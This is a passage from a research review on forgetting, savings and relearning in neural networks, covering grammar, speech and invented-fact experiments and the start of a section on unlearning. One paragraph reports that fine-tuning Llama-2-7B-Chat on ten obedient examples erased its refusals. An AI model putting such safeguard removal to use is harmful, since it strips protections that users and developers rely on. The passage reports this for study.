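|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 120 | −20 | −100 | 80 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the first case, the earlier training still saves 80 steps, even though relearning takes longer than first learning did, as it does with the clothing images in the optimizer comparison. In the second case, the whole saving comes from faster learning in general.

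T_new cancels out of the equation, so the equation cannot be used to tell whether the new task was harder or easier than the old one. One safeguard is to rotate the tasks between runs, so that each is the old task in some runs and the new task in others. Davidson and Mozer rotated their tasks this way, but they trained old and new tasks together and in unequal amounts.

T_old and T_new should also come from copies of the same checkpoint. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that their models did better on Vietnamese after a block of English than after a block of Japanese, so T_new depends even on when in the cycle it is measured. Their design could also provide T_old, since every language in the rotation keeps returning, but their main results cover only Vietnamese.

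The network may have kept something useful from the old task even when the last column shows zero, because a bias against the old answers, like the one in the optimizer comparison, could cancel out the benefit.

Some learners, like the Atari agents that stopped improving, never reach the criterion again, so their T_old is undefined. An evaluator can instead give every learner the same amount of training and compare average performance over that period. The difference in average performance splits into two parts in the same way.

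### Attempts to score recovery

Recovery has proved difficult to turn into a general score. In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) developed measures for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose systems ranged from household robots to agents that play the strategy game StarCraft. They wanted one score for keeping old skills, Performance Maintenance, and another for regaining them, Performance Recovery. Their final set of five measures included Performance Maintenance but not Performance Recovery.

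Performance Recovery was based on recovery time, the amount of experience a system needed to return to its old level after a drop. The measure was the slope of a straight line fitted to these times over the system's lifetime, and a negative slope meant that recovery was getting faster. Some systems never returned to their old level, and others had scores so noisy that the researchers could not tell when they had recovered. Fitting a slope to these uncertain times made the noise worse. The slope is also a questionable target because a system that always recovers in ten steps has a slope of zero, and so scores worse than one that improves from 1,000 steps to 500.

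The final set includes a measure of learning speed, sample efficiency, which compares a system with one trained on a single task. One team used it to help choose between two image classifiers. The first learned faster, with an efficiency of 3.40 against 1.61, but scored −20.81 on maintenance against the other's −0.44. The team continued with the more stable one. Across all the systems, efficiency and maintenance had a correlation of only −0.25, so faster learners had only a weak tendency to forget more.

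Baker and colleagues recommend a simple performance threshold for deciding whether a system has learned a task. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, use such a threshold to measure recovery. Their agents work through five tasks in a small grid world, such as finding a key and unlocking a door, and then meet the tasks again. An agent has recovered when it reaches 90% of the best success rate that agents trained on that task alone typically achieve. These are the results for five of the ten methods:

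| Method | Steps to recover (millions) | Backward transfer | Tasks above threshold at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network for every task | 7.75 | −0.283 | 2% |
| Ordinary continued training | 6.55 | −0.262 | 14% |
| EWC | 5.58 | −0.014 | 5% |
| One stored solution per task | 5.49 | −0.054 | 24% |
| TeLAPA | 3.35 | −0.303 | 25% |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. TeLAPA, Lillo and Cheney's own method, stores about 256 different solutions for each task and briefly tries several when a task begins. TeLAPA had the fastest average recovery of the ten methods but the worst backward transfer. EWC had the best backward transfer but took two-thirds longer than TeLAPA to recover. The 95% intervals for recovery time extend about 2 to 2.5 million steps either side, so the ranking by recovery time could change with more runs.

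The last two columns also give conflicting results on retention. EWC lost almost nothing by backward transfer, yet it finished with far fewer tasks above the threshold than TeLAPA. An agent can score well on backward transfer by learning little, since it then has little to lose. This explains only part of the gap, because EWC reached the threshold on 41% of the tasks during first training, not far below TeLAPA's 50%. A threshold also counts a task as a complete failure even when performance falls only slightly below it.

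TeLAPA's fast recovery depends on a library of saved solutions, so it does not show how much survives in a single network after later training. Fast recovery in *Neural Subspace Reallocation* (2026) also depends on saved weights. The paper measures how many batches a learner needs to regain 97% of its original accuracy when tasks return in a cycle. On a five-task schedule, its method needed 1.3 batches with a bank of saved add-on weights and 13.3 without. For a user, a saved copy may be as good as a memory in the weights. The 97% criterion also favours weak learners, because 97% of a low score is easier to reach, whereas Lillo and Cheney use the same threshold for every method.

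Widely used benchmark scores still leave out recovery. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the usual measures as average performance, forgetting and forward transfer, which is the speed of learning each task relative to learning it from scratch. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting defects in industrial products, reports average performance over the whole sequence and backward transfer. It treats forgetting as a concern because an inspection system may have to inspect old components again, which is also a reason to measure relearning.

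*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) and a robot study, *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), report a "plasticity" score based on performance on each task just after training on it. This score does not measure speed directly, because two learners that reach the same level get the same score even if one got there much sooner.

Some newer benchmarks test AI agents that can store experience outside their weights. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repairs programs over 12 rounds, and three of the nine types of repair come up twice. The benchmark tracks how well the agent acquires and retains skills, but an evaluator could also use it to compare improvement on old and new tasks. For example, ordering problems appear in round 3 and return in round 12, while tie-breaking problems first appear in round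 11. Every round provides the same number of practice tasks, so the agent's improvement in rounds 11 and 12 could be compared if the two types of repair are equally hard.

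## Networks that lose a grammar or a language and learn it again

It is hard to say why a network is slow to relearn a game or a set of photographs, because nobody knows exactly what it had learned before. Luo and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by training networks on an artificial grammar, so they knew every rule and could choose which ones to leave out of later training. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) switched speech recognition models from one human language to another and compared them with models that had a different language history. Both teams measured outputs, internal activity and relearning.

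### Reading old knowledge from a network's activity

Researchers usually probe a network's representations with a linear classifier. They freeze the network, run old examples through it and train the classifier to predict the right answers from the activity of one layer. If the classifier does well on held-out examples, the information is still there, even if the network's own answers are wrong. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) defines representation forgetting as the fall in probe accuracy from one checkpoint to a later one, with a new classifier trained for each.

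They give the example of a network in which later training only shuffles the order of the features that reach the output layer. Its accuracy would collapse, because the output layer's weights would still be matched to the old order, but the features would be as useful as before.

In one experiment, a network learned to sort photographs into five classes and then into five others. Its accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, while the accuracy of a probe near the output fell only from 86% to 80%. Probes on the earliest layers lost no accuracy. In a sequence of ten tasks, accuracy on the first task ended at 21%, but a probe still reached 65%. A network four times as wide also ended at 21%, but its probe reached 71%, so the extra width had a benefit that output accuracy didn't show.

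Probe accuracy needs a baseline, just as relearning time does. A network that has never seen a task can still have features that suit it, because photographs of different things have much in common. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore divide the loss in accuracy by what the network had gained from the task:

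(accuracy just after the task − accuracy now) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it).

A value of 1 means the whole gain has been lost. In a sequence of 19 image tasks, the value soon came close to 1 for all but the first few tasks, whether it was calculated from the network's own accuracy or a probe's.

They also trained matched models on the same sequence with one task left out. Right after a task, probe accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points higher in the network that had trained on it than in the matched model. By the end of the sequence, the difference was at most 2.3 points. Most of what the network retained from the early tasks seemed to be information it could also have learned from the others. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the probe experiment on another set of images and found that accuracy again fell quickly to its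 level before the task.

Probes can also mislead about what a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes. In its last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the model's activity for the parts of the image that contained shapes. Yet replacing that activity with activity from an image with a different count didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same replacement changed the answer. A low score may also mean only that the probe is too simple, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

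In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features in image networks. They found that many features that seemed to disappear came back after a simple linear map realigned the new activity with the old. The realignment worked less well as the network learned more tasks.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

In the grammar that Luo and colleagues used, every sequence starts from a single hidden symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and four rounds produce 16 visible tokens. The first rule applied is at level 4, and the rules at level 1 produce the visible tokens. Each level has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs, called synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so a reader who knows the rules can always work out which ones produced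 a sequence.

The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token in 128 million such sequences. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, so the network could not memorize them all. Further training used only three of the six pairs for each symbol, at every level, so the deleted rules no longer appeared in the data. This training introduced no new rules and no penalty for using the deleted ones.

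The researchers followed the deleted rules in three ways:

- **Use.** They let the network generate sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. Under the full grammar the rate is 0.5.
- **Representation.** They trained a linear probe to name a hidden symbol from the network's activity, using only sequences with kept rules, and tested it on sequences where a deleted rule had expanded that symbol. A second test compared the network's activity before and after they swapped a kept pair for a deleted synonym.
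- **Relearning.** They trained the network on the full grammar again, with a new optimizer state, and counted the steps until its use of deleted rules was back to 0.45.

This probe largely avoids the baseline problem because Luo and colleagues drew the pairs at random. A network that had never encountered a deleted pair would have almost no way to identify the symbol it stood for. They also tested whether the network used the information by giving it text written with deleted rules and measuring how well it predicted a continuation that followed the kept rules.

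### Why outputs change long before representations

Use of the deleted rules fell to almost zero, first at level 1 and last at level 4. The representations stayed nearly unchanged for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the network could still interpret deleted rules in the text it was given, with predictions close to the best possible. This ability began to decline at about the same time as the representations. Networks trained on larger grammars, with eight or ten synonyms per symbol, followed the same pattern.

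The two changes depend differently on the learning rate η. Adam moves each weight by roughly η per step, so if the steps keep pointing the same way, a weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, most of them cancel and it travels only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore

d/η for a steady push, and (d/η)² for a random walk.

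Moving a distance of 100 step lengths takes 100 steps in a straight line and about 10,000 in a random walk. Tripling the learning rate should make steady change three times as fast and random change nine times as fast.

Luo and colleagues tried three values of the learning rate η. The time for the outputs to change was proportional to 1/η, and the time for the representations to change was proportional to 1/η². Late in training, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew roughly as √t. These results suggest that the new data steadily train the network not to use the deleted rules but do not consistently damage or protect its representations of them, which degrade through the noise of training on random batches. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, had already found that this noise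 alone can make a small network's representations drift.

In another experiment that supports this, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped pushing a token down once its score was far enough below the highest score. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall, but the representations declined exactly as before. Continued suppression therefore did not cause their decline.

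A weak pull toward the original weights delayed the erosion, and a strong pull prevented it. Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, could speed it up. None of these changed how quickly the network stopped using the deleted rules. Two networks can therefore both have output retention close to zero even though one still represents the old rules almost perfectly and the other has lost them.

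Palit and colleagues also found a quick loss of access followed by slow erosion. In their case, however, a shared, reversible shift made the old facts inaccessible, and the erosion was partly systematic.

### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues compared relearning with the time that a network with random weights needed to learn the full grammar:

| Rules | Relearning after outputs changed but before representations did | Relearning after representations were lost |
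|---|---|---|
| Level 4 (top) | Faster than a new network | Faster |
| Level 3 | Faster | Slower |
| Level 2 | Faster | Slower |
| Level 1 (visible tokens) | Slower | Slower |

These results come from a single run, while the output and representation results above are averages over three or four runs. The order of the levels could therefore be less regular than it appears in the table.

Before the representations changed, the advantage over a new network was larger at higher levels. One likely reason is that higher levels are much harder to learn the first time. The theory that Luo and colleagues use predicts that level 2 takes about 36 times as much data as level 1, and that levels 3 and 4 each take six times as much as the level below. A network that still represents the rules can skip most of this learning and only has to start using them again. The time this takes probably grows much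 less from level to level, since the time to stop using the rules grew by a factor of only about 1.7.

The same reasoning explains why savings is negative at level 1. A new network learns which tokens go together in very few steps, so prior training can save hardly any, and the retrained network must first overcome its bias against the deleted pairs. The level 1 result alone would suggest that the network had kept nothing, even when the probe could read the deleted rules almost perfectly.

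Relearning time therefore reflects more than stored information. At every level it rose with the length of the restricted training, and the rise began while probe accuracy was still close to 100%. Meanwhile, the network kept lowering the probability of the deleted rules, although it already almost never used them in generated text. Generated text will look much the same whether a network gives a deleted continuation a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million. But returning the probability to a half means raising its log-odds by 6.9 in the first case and 13.8 in the second, which takes twice as long if each step adds the same amount.

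The probe can separate this growing bias from the loss of the rules themselves, but a step count cannot. The step count does include retraining that the probe misses, all of which is needed to restore the old behaviour. Retraining the networks that had been trained with the changed loss would test this explanation well, because their bias stopped growing early while their representations eroded as usual.

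The retrained network had also kept half the grammar, which might explain the advantage that remained at level 4 even if it had lost every deleted rule. The experiment did not include a matched network trained only on the kept rules to test this.

### From two languages to one

Luo and colleagues included a matched model in an experiment with ordinary text. They trained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French from one sentence to the next, then continued training it on English only. The model stopped writing French well before step 100.

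They tracked the model's representations by comparing its activity on normal sentences with its activity on the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. For French, the two became much more alike after about step 100, which suggests that the model was losing its ability to represent the meaning of a French sentence.

They then retrained copies from several checkpoints on the bilingual text and measured how well each predicted French:

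- The copy from step 100 recovered almost immediately, although the model had already stopped writing French.
- Copies from step 1,000 onward took much longer, almost as long as a model that had learned only English.
- A model with random weights took longer still.

Comparison with the English-only model showed that the later copies had kept very little French. Most of their head start over a new network came from knowing English, so comparing them only with a new network would have overstated how much French they had kept. Results were similar when French was the language that remained, and with English and Turkish, which have less in common than English and French.

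The researchers also retrained two open coding models, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on programs that used only one of several formatting styles. These models showed a similar gap between outputs and representations in only some cases.

### Speech models that switched languages

The bilingual model lost almost all of its French after long training on English. Plantinga and colleagues found a small but lasting trace of an earlier language in speech models, using a comparison that also accounted for related languages. Their models had about 109 million weights and learned to transcribe speech. In the main example, a model trained on German for 8,400 updates, after which it got 13.8% of German words wrong, and then switched abruptly to French.

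After the switch, the researchers tested how much German remained by connecting the model's listening layers to the output layers of a German model. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a word had fallen to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% when the output layers received scrambled input, so they were getting almost nothing useful from the audio. Such a collapse can happen even if much of the information is still there in another form, as in Davari and colleagues' example of shuffled features. In French, the model ended up at 93.6%, about the same as the 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

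The researchers then trained three kinds of model on German until they reached 70% accuracy. Models that had started with German needed 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models (95% interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English before switching to French. These figures imply that starting with English reduced the steps needed by less than 2% compared with the French-only models. Because English and German are closely related, most of the advantage seems to come from German itself rather than from an early change of language or from Germanic sounds in general.

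The saving is modest, and the researchers call the 70% threshold arbitrary. But all three models were already good at French, so the saving excludes much of the general skill that a network with random weights would lack.

Internal activity gave a less definite result. The researchers measured how similarly two models organized the same 500 German recordings. In the lowest four of the twelve listening layers, the model that had started with German kept 8.3% of the possible extra similarity to a German model, and the one that had started with English kept 6.3%. The intervals overlapped widely, so this measure, unlike relearning, could not distinguish a trace of German from a trace of any Germanic language.

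In a linear probe for speech sounds, early German did have an advantage over early English, in the lower and middle layers but not the upper ones. To find out which layers made relearning faster, the researchers swapped groups of layers between the model that had started with German and the French-only model. They trained each altered model on a little French, with nearly all its weights fixed, so that it could adjust to its new layers, and then retrained it on German. Swapping the lowest layers reduced the difference in relearning speed the most. In the abstract, the researchers make the stronger claim that the advantage disappeared.

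Moving the layers tests whether the information in a particular place helps the network relearn. A probe shows only where information is readable, and the step count in an ordinary relearning test shows only that something in the network helps.

Plantinga and colleagues designed the experiment to resemble the experience of children adopted abroad, who often lose their first language completely. Earlier studies found that Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands had no conscious memory of Korean but relearned its sound contrasts faster than other people learned them, though they had no advantage in grammar. A common explanation for the faster relearning is that the brain is especially open to language in early childhood. The models had no such period, since their learning rate never fell after the initial warm-up, but early experience had a lasting effect on the layers closest to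 the audio input.

The researchers conclude that a lasting trace is not enough to prove a biological window, though they do not rule one out. Their models do not mature as children do, and the tests covered the sounds of a language but not its grammar. The models also received no German input after the switch, whereas many people who lose a language still encounter it occasionally.

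## Made-up facts taught to pretrained language models

The speech models that had started with German needed about 14% fewer steps to relearn it, but that figure doesn't show which of the language's many sounds, words and spellings they had kept. A single invented fact is easier to control, and it can't have appeared in a language model's pretraining (the initial training on a very large body of text). An experimenter can teach the model the fact, train it on other things until it answers less reliably, and then teach it the fact again.

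Even then, fast relearning could come from familiarity with the invented name, the answer word or the style of the sentences. The control in Zhou's experiment is meant to rule out these explanations.

### One fact with three histories

One of Zhou's facts is that the element of Myrorak, an invented entity, is zoridium. A model in the experiment could have any of three histories with this fact:

| History | First block of statements | Second block of statements |
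|---|---|---|
| Taught the fact | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Taught a wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

Each block used five different wordings, so every history had ten statements.

The control model was trained on text about Myrorak and on text that gives zoridium as the element of something else, but never on text that links the two. If the taught model later learns the fact faster than the control, familiarity with the name or the answer can't be the reason.

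The remaining difference is that the control has never read a sentence that gives Myrorak any element, so the taught model might gain an advantage just from having seen that slot filled. The third history tests this with a model that learned the wrong word, "queltrium", and has therefore seen the slot filled as often as the taught model.

### How the experiment ran

Zhou used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model with about 1.5 billion weights, and trained all of them. There were 576 invented facts, of which Zhou kept 192 for the final test. The experiment had four stages:

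1. Each model trained on the statements for its histories. Zhou stopped all the models in a group at the same step, once every one of them had passed a check that the teaching had worked. This took 500 or 750 steps.
2. All the models then had the same further training on about 3,000 new facts, with no repetition of the old ones.
3. At several points in this further training, Zhou loaded the saved weights and retrained a copy on one fact at a time, with a new optimizer for every run. Whatever the history, the copy received the same two statements of the correct fact, in wordings that were new to it.
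4. Zhou tested the copies after different numbers of updates, up to 64, with two questions that had not appeared in any training.

Zhou also rotated the facts among the histories, so that a fact taught to one model was a control fact for another. Each comparison therefore used models relearning the same fact, so differences in difficulty between facts can't bias it. The main comparison had only the taught and control histories. Zhou then rebuilt the experiment with all three histories and ran both versions with three random seeds.

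### Savings in log-odds

Zhou scored the correct answer by its probability p relative to a fixed set of candidate answers, and converted this to log-odds:

L = ln [p / (1 − p)].

Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. Each additional unit, called a nat, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For each history, the gain G is how far L rises above its own starting value over the first 16 relearning updates. Savings is the difference between two gains:

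S = G(taught) − G(control).

S differs from Ebbinghaus's savings, which is a fraction of the original learning effort. A model that has retained more when relearning starts will reach a fixed criterion sooner, even if it learns no faster. Savings includes that head start, whereas S counts only what the model gains after relearning begins.

The drawback is that S is useful only once the models have forgotten a good deal. A model that still remembers the fact has little left to gain, and this ceiling makes its S low. Before any further training, S averaged −4.89, although the taught models knew the facts and the controls did not. If savings had been measured by counting steps to criterion, the same models would have scored nearly perfectly.

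### What Zhou found

Zhou had chosen in advance to compare the models after 100 steps of further training. S averaged 0.177 nats across the three seeds (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162), and each seed's 95% interval was above zero. An increase of 0.177 nats multiplies the odds by 1.19, which would raise a probability from 50% to 54%.

In the three-history version, models that had learned the wrong answer, "queltrium", had no such advantage, gaining 0.002 nats less than the controls on average. The taught models still gained more than the controls, but their advantage was clearly above zero in only two of the three seeds.

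Learning the wrong answer first gave no benefit, which suggests that familiarity with the slot does not explain the savings. Familiarity could still contribute, because a model that has learned "queltrium" also has to overcome that answer, which could cancel the benefit of knowing the slot. The shuffled pairs in the human experiments have the same problem. Zhou therefore treats the difference between the taught and wrong-answer models as an upper limit on the savings. A model that had seen the slot filled with a different word every time would be a better control, since no single wrong answer would compete with the right one.

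Most of the advantage came early. It peaked at about the second update and had nearly gone by the sixteenth.

Savings changed little over much of the further training:

| Steps of further training | Average savings (nats) | Seeds with clearly positive savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.89 | 0 of 3 |
| 25 | −2.72 | 0 of 3 |
| 50 | 0.205 | 3 of 3 |
| 100 | 0.177 | 3 of 3 |
| 150 | 0.211 | 3 of 3 |
| 250 | 0.177 | 3 of 3 |
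| 400 | 0.158 | 2 of 3 |

From step 50 to step 250, savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21. Over the same steps, the taught models' lead over the controls before relearning fell to a low of about 0.4 nats between steps 75 and 125, then grew again without practice on the old facts. Old facts also returned without practice in the experiments by Palit and colleagues. Within this range, forgetting measured at the output did not indicate how much a model's earlier learning would help it relearn. But three seeds are too few to rule out a slow decline in savings, and the ceiling distorts the score before step 50 and perhaps again near the end.

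### The saving in updates

Zhou also counted the updates needed to bring the correct answer to a probability of 90%. After 100 steps of further training, the taught models needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the controls. For comparison, Zhou used 192 facts that the models had never seen in any form, which typically took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to learn. The saving is about 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact.

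This percentage is less certain than S. The new facts differ from the relearned ones, so one group might be harder to learn. In one of the three seeds, the interval for the saving ran from −0.10 to 1.66 updates, which includes zero. Zhou did not test the models between the second and fourth updates, where the typical new fact crossed 90%, and had to estimate the crossing point by interpolation. A lower learning rate would spread relearning over more updates and make small differences easier to measure.

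Zhou's percentage also differs from the usual savings measure because it divides the saving by the learning time for facts whose names and links were new to the model, rather than by the control's own relearning time. If familiarity with the names already makes the controls faster, the usual formula would give more than 18%.

A more important difference is that the 90% level is a fixed criterion, so the number of updates needed to reach it also reflects the taught models' head start. Suppose a taught model begins relearning with a 30% probability of the right answer and the control begins with 22%, a gap of 0.4 nats in log-odds. If the control then gains 2 nats, it reaches 68%. The taught model would reach 76% with the same gain and 79% with an extra 0.18 nats. With the extra gain, 8 of the 11 percentage points between the two models would come from the head start and 3 from faster learning.

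### How far the result supports memory of the fact

The head start was about 0.4 nats, more than twice the savings, which also affects how S should be interpreted. None of the training settings that Zhou tried made the taught models forget more without seriously damaging them. The experiment therefore shows that a partly forgotten fact is quicker to relearn, which is a weaker result than savings for a fact the model can no longer recall at all. Groninger and Groninger found the stronger result in people.

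If a head start simply left less to gain, it would make S too low. But the relation could be more complicated, so Zhou adjusted for it in two ways. The first method fits a straight line relating each fact's savings to its head start and estimates savings at a head start of zero. The second fits smooth curves of gain against starting level and compares histories at equal starting levels. Savings remained positive in every seed with both methods. The second method gave 0.222, 0.264 and 0.248, all higher than the unadjusted figures.

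Both adjustments need enough taught and control facts with similar starting levels. With too few, the fitted lines extend beyond the data and the result depends on their assumed shape. Neither method can adjust for differences in behaviour that the test questions don't detect. Zhou claims only that savings stays positive after adjustment for the measured behaviour.

The adjustment also removes some evidence of the memory being measured, because the model has a head start as a result of having learned the fact. The adjusted result shows only whether earlier learning helps beyond what the model's answers already show. A measure of the total benefit of having taught the fact should include the head start.

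The practical effect is small in this setting, since teaching a fact takes about four updates and earlier learning saves less than one. All the evidence comes from fully fine-tuning one small model on invented facts, which a model may store differently from facts that appeared many times in pretraining. Zhou also used only three seeds, which provide little evidence of how much savings would vary across many more models.

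### The attempt to match behaviour exactly

Zhou had planned a stricter test that would have avoided most of the argument about head starts. It would have measured savings at a point in the further training where taught and control models gave practically the same answers. This required a small gap in log-odds and a Jensen–Shannon distance within a limit of 0.03. Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical.

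No usable training run met this condition. The smallest distance between the taught and control models was about 0.042, above the limit of 0.03. The limit was too strict, because even models with the same history that differed only in their random seed were at least 0.040 apart on average and would have counted as different. Zhou at first thought the taught models had not been made to forget enough.

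By this measure, taught and control models were therefore almost as close to each other as two models with the same history. That doesn't mean their behaviour is equivalent, because the distance covers all the candidate answers and can obscure a modest difference on the correct one. The variation between seeds shows that a limit below 0.040 is too strict, but it doesn't justify treating any particular larger difference as unimportant. Zhou therefore dropped the claim that the models were equivalent and compared their gains instead.

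An evaluator planning a similar test should measure the distance between models that share a history before setting the limit, and should keep the wording of the test questions the same. When Zhou asked a single model the same questions in different wordings, the distance between its answers averaged 0.191, nearly five times the difference between seeds.

### Facts with wrong answers but raised probabilities

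Zhou's models had not completely forgotten the facts. O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, studied facts for which models failed every test question, but used no retraining to measure what the models retained of those facts.

O'Neill taught Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, 20 invented facts one after another, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C. He trained a LoRA add-on for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. He trained some models on little more than the fact's own sentence, repeated many times, and others on varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and worked consequences.

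After the twentieth fact, the models trained on repeated sentences answered 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for those trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%. The difference came mainly from how the later facts were taught. Using varied examples for them raised retention of an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while how the earlier fact was taught had no detectable effect. Training on varied examples also changed the weights less, which may explain part of the benefit.

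Across three runs with repeated sentences, a model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. O'Neill then measured how much the log-probability of the fact's original sentence had risen between the original pretrained model and the point just after the model learned the fact, and what share of that gain remained. The median was about 69%. In an earlier version of the paper, which corrected for general drift in the model, the figure was 57% to 67%.

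Retention expressed as a percentage of a log-probability gain can sound larger than it is. If teaching raised a sentence's log-probability by 10 nats and 69% of that gain remains, the sentence is about 22 times less probable than it was just after teaching, though still about 1,000 times as probable as it was before.

Of 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 (69%) contained material from a fact the model had learned later. O'Neill identifies this in the main text as the newest fact, so a question about Zorvathine might produce material from whatever the model had learned last. O'Neill concludes that the later training left much of the old fact in place but redirected the questions that used to retrieve it.

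This is fairly indirect evidence about storage. A raised probability for one sentence might reflect a memorized string of words that the model can't use to answer questions. O'Neill acknowledges that the experiment does not show that the forgotten facts are recoverable.

O'Neill also put each fact's sentence back into the prompt, the text that the model reads before answering. After being taught 20 facts with varied examples, the models then answered 77% of questions about the facts' consequences correctly. They could still use a fact they were given, but this doesn't show that anything had survived in the weights, since the prompt contained the fact. The same models scored 74% on facts they had never learned when the prompt supplied those. Their accuracy on a mixed set of unrelated problems also fell from 81% to 62%, so some of the failures may have come from a decline in general ability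 rather than a loss of access to a particular fact.

O'Neill could test relearning with only a little more training, by retraining some copies of the final model on the forgotten facts and others on the invented facts it had never learned. If the copies learned the forgotten facts no faster, the raised log-probability would have little value for relearning. If they learned them much faster, log-probability could be used to predict, with little computation, which facts need only a short refresher.

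### Recovery by practising other facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They retrained their models but tested them on facts that were not part of the retraining.

The researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. They first trained a model from random weights on short biographies of 100,000 of these people. In Task 0, they trained it to answer questions about people from those biographies, which gave it practice in using stored facts but added no new ones. In Task 1, the model learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people.

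Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 of Task 1's 62,500 steps. To find out whether the model still had the old facts, the researchers retrained saved checkpoints with one pass through half of the Task 0 questions, then tested each on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the one from the end of Task 1.

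As in Hinton and Plaut's experiment, the model did not practise the test items, so it would have scored close to zero if it had lost them. But in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the two halves also share a question format, and practice on one half can restore the model's ability to answer questions of that kind.

They explain the forgetting by distinguishing a model's underlying knowledge from its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They argue that early training on Task 1 destroys task alignment while mostly sparing the knowledge. Consistent with this account, the weight changes during the first 150 steps lay in nearly the same directions as the changes that had taught the model Task 0, as if training were undoing them. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared shift they found toward the new answers may be one concrete form of this loss of task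 alignment.

Freezing the lowest layers during Task 1 raised final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data instead raised it to 77%. The model reached 96% after retraining, so even the better method left a good deal of stored knowledge inaccessible.

The recovery test shows that the facts were stored, but it doesn't measure relearning speed. Every checkpoint received the same amount of retraining, on half of Task 0. By the figures in the paper's appendices, that is about 150,000 questions, or roughly 3,100 updates at the usual batch size, about 20 times as many as it took to cause the collapse. Since every checkpoint recovered almost completely, the test can't show whether some would have done so after 50 updates and others only after 2,000. Recording accuracy throughout the retraining would show this with little extra computation.

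Zheng and colleagues give another example of short retraining. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a language model trained by its developers to refuse harmful requests, refused every such request in a standard test. Training it for ten passes on ten examples of a completely obedient assistant reduced its refusal rate to zero, and another ten passes on ten examples of refusals restored the rate to about 99%.

The model relearned very quickly by ordinary standards, but without a reference condition this isn't evidence of savings. It also learned to obey from ten examples, so it may be easy to train in either direction. A matched model that never had safety training might learn to refuse just as quickly from the same ten examples.

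They also found recovery without any old examples, in a sequence of eight real tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71% on judging the tone of financial texts just after learning the task. Its score fell to zero after training on science questions, then rose to 62% after training on arithmetic, the next task. An evaluator who tested it only after the science questions would have concluded that the model had lost the skill.

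Of these experiments, only Zhou's measures relearning speed against a matched control. O'Neill's log-probabilities and Zheng and colleagues' main recovery test measure storage, which may or may not predict relearning speed. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether signs of stored knowledge predict relearning in models from which developers had tried to remove chosen knowledge. They scored how often a trace of that knowledge appeared in a model's internal activity when its answers no longer showed it. Models with higher scores generally needed fewer updates to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). But the score was hardly better than chance at predicting which individual facts would come back.

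## Relearning as a test of whether knowledge was deliberately removed

Song and colleagues tested models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge. Developers use it when they want a model to lose private data, copyrighted text or dangerous technical knowledge, and retraining it from scratch would be too expensive. They divide the material into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep.

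Unlearning aims for low retention and slow relearning of the forget set, the opposite of what is wanted from a continual learner. But a model that never saw the forget set could still learn it, so an unlearned model only needs to take as long as that one would. The never-taught model, which Zhou used as a control, is the target here.

### Why low accuracy is not enough

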